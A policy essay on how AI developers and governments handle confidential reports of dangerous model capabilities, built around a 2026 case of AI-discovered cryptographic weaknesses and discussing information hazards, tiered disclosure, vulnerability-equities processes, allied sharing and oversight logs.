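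On 2 December, the NSA publicly urged owners of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. In its notice, the NSA called the companies' discoveries and quantum computing together a "significant threat" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The same day, the NSA and two other agencies judged in a joint statement that recent AI advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography now in use. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Apple, backed the call to upgrade that night.

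Upgrading encryption may be urgent years before any attack works, because spies can record encrypted messages today and read them once they have a method. Suppose a ministry needs four years to replace its encryption, its messages must stay secret for 15 years, and an attack becomes practical in ten. A message sent just before the replacement is finished must stay secret until year 19, but an attacker could read it in year 10. Under the same assumptions, a message that only needs to stay secret for a month would be safe.

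The agencies did not say this explicitly or identify the discoveries. Two days earlier, Anthropic had published separate research on a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, which some of the new post-quantum standards use. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, found it unclear whether the agencies meant that research. They also noted that the NSA told operators in its guidance to remove several encryption methods, without claiming that anyone had broken or weakened them.

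Other people supplied details that the NSA's notice had left out. The headline of Tangermann (2026), *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, went further than the notice had. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed that he had been briefed, then told readers which two families of algorithms to worry about. The NSA's guidance had suggested a larger version of one of them as a stopgap.

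Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels. According to Martin's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (2026), the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, cleared up part of the confusion on 3 December by confirming that the discovery was new and valid, concerned algorithms in use, and was separate from Anthropic's published research. He would not name the algorithms and referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA. The prime minister's office described the danger as neither imminent nor pervasive, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026). This was clearer than the American wording, which left open whether the threat might be immediate for a few systems.

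The Financial Times reported the same day that unreleased models had made the discoveries, and the companies confirmed it on 5 December (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). They coordinated their statement with the administration. By then the week's conflicting warnings had "rattled markets" (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*), and Bitcoin had fallen sharply. Anyone briefed before 2 December could have profited by betting on that fall. There is no sign that anyone did, but such briefings should come with a written ban on trading.

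The companies withheld the names of the algorithms, their methods and their "exact discovery timelines". They also restricted access to the findings and began strengthening the safeguards on their models, including internal ones, so that nobody could use them to develop similar attacks.

Officials wrote guidance, told an ally and arranged support from large companies before the details became public. This is good evidence that governments can act on a confidential warning. VandeHei reports that the NSA's public warning came sooner than even the companies had expected.

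The case doesn't show whether the companies reported the weakness promptly. If the talks began at the end of summer, officials had about ten weeks' notice that something might be coming. But discussing general progress is different from reporting a particular weakness, which the companies could have done a day or three months after discovering it. They had a reason to keep the dates from the public, because a date might help a rival work out how capable a model has to be to make the same discovery, but that reason doesn't apply to an inspector with a security clearance.

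### Why the bare fact can help an attacker

An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2011. It covers recipes and computer code, but also the bare fact that an attack is possible, because someone who learns that fact also learns where to look.

Suppose a hostile agency could spend $50 million searching for a certain kind of flaw, and finding one would be worth $1 billion to it. If it thinks the search has a 2% chance of success, the expected payoff is $20 million, which is less than the cost, so it doesn't search. Then a company announces that it has found such a flaw, without revealing any technical details. The agency raises its estimate to 30%, which raises the expected payoff to $300 million, so it decides to search.

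Warnings have drawn attention to dangerous weapons before. Ayman al-Zawahiri, who went on to lead al-Qaeda, wrote in a 1999 memo that his side had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. A journalist later found the memo on a computer in Kabul.

A developer can also reveal a secret by going silent. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Outsiders could make a similar guess if an AI company suddenly stopped a line of research. Before OpenAI had confirmed that its models had found anything, The Information reported that the company was keeping its AI off encryption-breaking mathematics.

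The hazard is smaller when capable attackers would have looked anyway. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, so a third laboratory with similar models could probably do the same. The companies themselves wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs". Keeping quiet can also do harm, because a hospital that isn't warned may not know to upgrade its encryption. A public warning therefore makes most sense when the public, or the companies that serve it, can do something useful in response. They can in cryptography, but there is usually much less they can do about a new way to make a pathogen.

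### A ladder of content

The table arranges what a developer might reveal from the least sensitive to the most sensitive. The examples are invented and deliberately general.

| What the developer reveals | Hacking example | Biology example | Who needs it | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A concern exists | An internal model has alarmed the security team | An internal model has alarmed the biosecurity team | A duty officer at one agency | A secure portal or phone line |
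| Field and severity | The model can attack software that many power companies use | The model gives expert-level help with part of making a weapon | Agencies that would have to respond | Named recipients who can't forward the report |
| Test scores | It took over a simulated network in six of ten attempts | It did better than most specialists on a laboratory problem-solving test | Government testers, such as CAISI or AISI | Encrypted storage with a log of readers |
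| Test methods | The tasks, tools and instructions | The questions and the marking guide | The few testers who will repeat the test | Classified storage, or reading at the developer's office |
| The finding | The flaw and a working attack | The instructions the model wrote | For hacking, whoever can fix the flaw; for biology, one or two specialists who check it | Direct, encrypted transfer, or no transfer at all |
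| The model | Access without misuse filters | Access without misuse filters | Testers with a secure facility | Supervised sessions, with no copy of the weights |

Each step up in detail makes a warning easier to check but also more useful to anyone who steals it. A developer should therefore start with the least detail the recipient needs to act, and share more when the recipient explains how it would use the extra information.

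The number of recipients matters as much as their trustworthiness. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 1% chance per year of exposing it through carelessness, theft or intent. Ten people will keep the secret for a year about 90% of the time, 100 people about 37% of the time, and 500 people less than 1% of the time. This assumes the risks are independent. If all 500 people read the report on one badly protected server, a single break-in could expose it however careful they are.

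Hacking and biology need different treatment when it comes to the most sensitive details. Engineers can't fix a software flaw without seeing it, so the developer has to share the finding, at least with the people who maintain the software. Biological threats have no equivalent quick fix, since a vaccine takes months at best. A health department that knows the general type of threat can stock up on medicines or watch for unusual illnesses. Sending it the model's instructions would add danger without adding much protection.

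There are exceptions, including one biological danger that engineers could partly fix. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft discovered that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that the software DNA suppliers use to screen orders often missed them. They told the suppliers and the US government first, helped to improve the screening, and published in 2025. They left the most sensitive data with an independent organisation that checks who is asking for it.

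The order of the ladder isn't perfect either. The name of a pathogen belongs under "field", but it could be more dangerous to share than a test score. In December, naming the affected algorithms would have shown attackers where to look, so the companies and agencies announced the severity and the recommended action and left the field vague. A warning form should probably have separate boxes for severity, recommended action and field, so that an official can forward "serious, upgrade by this date" without the rest.

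Within a week, Anthropic published one finding and withheld others. It showed its lattice research to outside cryptographers and the government before publishing it. According to the company, that result had no practical consequences for today's security systems, while the weaknesses it withheld affect algorithms now in use. That seems a sensible way to decide what to publish. Publication lets many more experts look for mistakes, which is valuable when nobody can yet use the result in an attack.

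The model belongs at the top because someone who steals it can use it to keep finding new flaws, whereas software makers can eventually fix a flaw whose details have been stolen.

### What the safeguards don't stop

**Classified channels** protect only the copy of a finding that is sent through them. The US government can generally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, so the developer's own record usually stays on the company's servers. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials worried that China could steal the companies' work on encryption, and notes that the companies are responsible for their own security. Classification also keeps the warning from most of the people who have to act on it. A water company's IT manager can't read a classified report, so somebody has to write an unclassified version, and the confusion of 2 December shows how hard that is to do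 well.

Restricting access to cleared staff reduces the chance that a recipient is careless or a spy, but cleared people can still leak. Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guard member who posted military secrets in an online chat group, both had clearances. Many of the best researchers are foreign nationals without clearances, so a small cleared team might have to write the developer's reports about work that their colleagues did and understand better.

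When officials **test the model on the developer's premises**, the weights and any dangerous output stay there. But the developer may see the test questions and learn what worries the government, so the NSA would presumably be reluctant to run a classified benchmark on a company's computers. Moving the model to a government building avoids this problem but creates another copy to guard, and AISI's incident in July showed that a government tester can also lose control of a model.

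An exemption from records requests does not protect information from hackers, and US agencies have a poor record of keeping them out. In 2015 the government revealed that hackers had taken background-check records on about 21.5 million people. NSA hacking tools appeared online in 2016 and 2017. In November 2026, The Record reported that the FBI was apparently facing a second data breach involving its National Crime Information Center. A single database of every developer's most dangerous findings would be a very attractive target. Agencies could reduce the risk by returning or destroying the most sensitive material after using it and keeping only a dated summary, but that would make their decisions harder to review later.

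**Limits on official use** are meant to reassure a developer that its report won't become evidence against it. Since 2002, US companies have been able to report weaknesses in critical infrastructure to the Department of Homeland Security with this protection. Officials can't use the information in a civil lawsuit without the company's consent, but they can use the same facts if they get them another way. Without this exception, a negligent company could protect itself by reporting everything.

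A similar guarantee for AI would be hard to extend to export bans, because officials can't forget what they have read about a dangerous model, and a company would struggle to prove that a later restriction was connected to its report. A complete ban on using reports would also be a mistake, since a government has to be able to respond when it learns that a model is out of control. A more realistic rule would let officials restrict a model on the basis of a report only through a published procedure, like the emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act.

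The difficulty with **delayed public summaries** is choosing when to publish them. A few weeks after the patch may be enough for an ordinary software flaw, but the wait could be very long for cryptography, because a June 2026 executive order gives US agencies until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum methods. If nothing were published until then, the public would wait nine years to learn how companies and officials had acted. Companies and officials could publish the technical part last and the rest much earlier, including when the company first suspected a problem, when it told the government, and how long officials took to reply.

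### When the recipient also breaks codes

The NSA protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones. If a developer tells it about a flaw in widely used software, the agency can help fix the flaw or use it to spy, but it usually can't keep spying through the flaw once it is fixed.

The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell a product's maker about a security flaw. Under the charter the White House published in 2017, an agency that discovers a flaw nobody else seems to know about submits it to a board. Its members come from the intelligence agencies and from departments including Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security, and the NSA runs its secretariat. The board weighs how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage an attack could do, and how useful the flaw is for intelligence or law enforcement.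 The charter favours telling the maker unless there is an overriding reason not to.

The standard example used to argue for caution in sharing dangerous details with governments is EternalBlue, an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Windows. The agency reportedly used the tool for more than five years and told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning that someone had stolen the tool. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, and the thieves published the tool in April. In May, criminals used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals and hit many victims who hadn't installed the patch.

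Flaws found by AI models put extra strain on this process, partly because there could be so many of them. The first unclassified figures showed that the government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, but not how many it kept secret. A capable model might find thousands, and a board of senior officials can't debate each one.

A more serious problem is that someone else may find the same flaw. In 2017 the research organisation RAND studied a collection of secret flaws and estimated that outsiders would discover about 5.7% of them within a year. At that rate, someone else would have about a 16% chance of finding a flaw that an agency kept secret for three years. If AI raised the yearly rate to a hypothetical 40%, that chance would be 78%. The case for keeping a flaw secret gets much weaker as models improve, because a rival would probably know about it too.

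Cryptography fits the process badly because an algorithm has no single maker who can patch it. But there is a precedent from the 1970s, when IBM researchers designing an encryption standard discovered a powerful method of attacking codes. The NSA already knew about the method and asked IBM to keep it secret. IBM agreed and designed the standard to resist the attack. Academic researchers published the method only around 1990, and IBM's Don Coppersmith confirmed the story in 1994. American users got a stronger standard, while the NSA kept an advantage over countries whose codes were weaker. Now that several companies are training models that are good at mathematics, a similar secret would be unlikely to last 16 years.

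In December 2026 the NSA urged people to stop relying on vulnerable encryption, which was the defensive choice. But it could have used the weaknesses before its announcement, and it might still use them against foreign networks that are slow to upgrade. There is no public evidence either way.

The NSA may want more control over code-breaking discoveries made with AI. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that the agency was considering rules that would give it a first look at significant discoveries of this kind. The rules could also require security clearances for sensitive work and limit how far commercial users can probe encryption for flaws. The NSA had shared the proposals with AI companies, but Reuters could not establish whether they would become formal rules or who would enforce them.

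According to the same report, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October and Google since November. Axios also reported a request to pause, though VandeHei was unsure whether every company had complied. On 8 December, the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Officials probably asked for something, since two news organisations with their own sources reported a request, and the disagreement may be partly about what counts as a pause.

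If the companies did pause, they have the same reason to say less next time that the June export ban gave them. In their joint statement, they defend cryptography research as a way to give defenders time, and cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing it won't stop adversaries. A temporary pause can still be reasonable while a company improves its security, since a stolen method would help an attacker immediately. A pause is harder to defend if it has no end date and the agency that asked for it benefits from unrepaired weaknesses.

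Developers can reduce this conflict of interest by sending a finding to the NSA and a defensive agency, such as CISA, at the same time. CAISI also took part in the cryptography talks, so the NSA was apparently not the only agency that knew. Developers can also keep the right to tell the affected software's maintainers after a fixed period, such as Project Zero's 90 days, unless officials justify a short extension in writing.

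The terms of any confidentiality agreement need particular care, because a developer that demanded strict secrecy to protect its own research could make it harder for officials to warn the people at risk. The 2017 charter recognises that agreements with private partners can restrict what the government may disclose.

### Which allies should hear, and how much?

A weakness in common encryption affects every country that uses it. But telling more governments means more people could leak the details, and most governments have spies who might want to exploit the weakness.

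The obvious candidates are the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. They already have classified channels and work together on this subject. In NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (22 June 2026), the heads of their cybersecurity agencies warned that frontier AI would transform hacking within months. Britain learned of the December discovery before the public statements were complete, but nobody has announced whether Canada, Australia, New Zealand or any EU government did.

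An ally should get technical details if they would let it do something that a general warning wouldn't. The NCSC has cryptographers who can check whether a discovery is real, and Whitehouse's public confirmation made the NSA's warning more credible. A country that buys most of its software from American companies needs to know how serious the problem is and when to finish upgrading, but it doesn't need to know how the attack works.

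This means many allies have to trust a warning they can't check, from an agency that has spied on some of them. British confirmation helps only a little, because the NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, which works very closely with the NSA and has the same conflict of interest. The rest of Europe would find the warning more convincing if a few French or German government cryptographers could examine the finding, though this would slightly increase the risk of a leak.

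A US developer can warn allied governments itself or leave that to Washington. In December the companies told Washington, which then told London. Using one channel makes it easier to track who knows what, and a US developer would take a risk by going to London first, given the export ban in June and the US-first testing request in September. But relying on Washington also lets American officials decide how long an ally stays exposed. A developer could ask the US government to agree in advance on a list of allies and a deadline for telling them, for example 14 days after the first report, with written reasons for any delay. The developer could not enforce this, but officials would at least have to decide deliberately.

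Some private companies need early notice more than most governments do. Cloudflare and the large cloud providers run much of the world's encryption, so a few dozen of their engineers can protect more people than a cabinet can. Prince's post shows the risk of telling them. Whoever briefs them should also supply the exact words they may use in public.

### Who checks a secret exchange?

VandeHei describes the NSA's dealings with the companies as "like a secret regulatory regime". He reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He still considers the handling of the encryption discoveries smart and proactive. That judgement may be fair in this case, but it depends on what a few insiders chose to tell a reporter.

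Governments and developers can keep a flaw secret while making the reporting rules public. The public could safely know that a company must report certain findings within three days, just as it could know the procedure in the unpublished US framework. Secrecy can also protect the company and the agency from criticism. The company may have reported late, and the agency may have failed to act on the report or used it to favour one developer. If both agree to keep quiet, nobody else will know enough to complain.

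In the United States, the congressional intelligence committees are the natural first choice for oversight. Their members can see classified material, and the law already requires intelligence agencies to keep them informed of significant activities. But the committees have few technical staff and rely mostly on what agencies tell them. The NSA's inspector general could examine the files directly, but is less independent than a court because a president can remove inspectors general. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, provides a further check by reviewing how GCHQ decides which flaws to disclose.

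An inspector needs records from both the developer and the agency. The developer would log when its staff first suspected a danger, when they confirmed it and when they sent the report. The agency would log when it received the report, who read it, whom it told and what it asked the developer to do. The inspector could then compare the two logs and easily spot a missing report or an unexplained six-week gap.

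A developer could make its log hard to falsify by publishing a hash of it every week, whether or not anything had happened. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a document, and changing even one word of the document produces a different string. Outsiders would learn nothing from the string. If the company released the log years later, anyone could recalculate the hash and confirm that nobody had rewritten the entries. This wouldn't catch a company that left a discovery out of its log, so the system would still need protected whistleblowers. But it would let Anthropic and OpenAI prove later how promptly they reported, without publishing the dates now.

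Agencies could also publish yearly totals, such as how many reports they received, the typical delay between discovery and report, and how often they asked a company to stop or limit its work. With so few frontier developers, even these figures could give something away. If an agency usually received two reports a year and then announced nine, foreign rivals would wonder why. Publishing the totals a year late, and combining them across developers and fields, would remove most of that risk.
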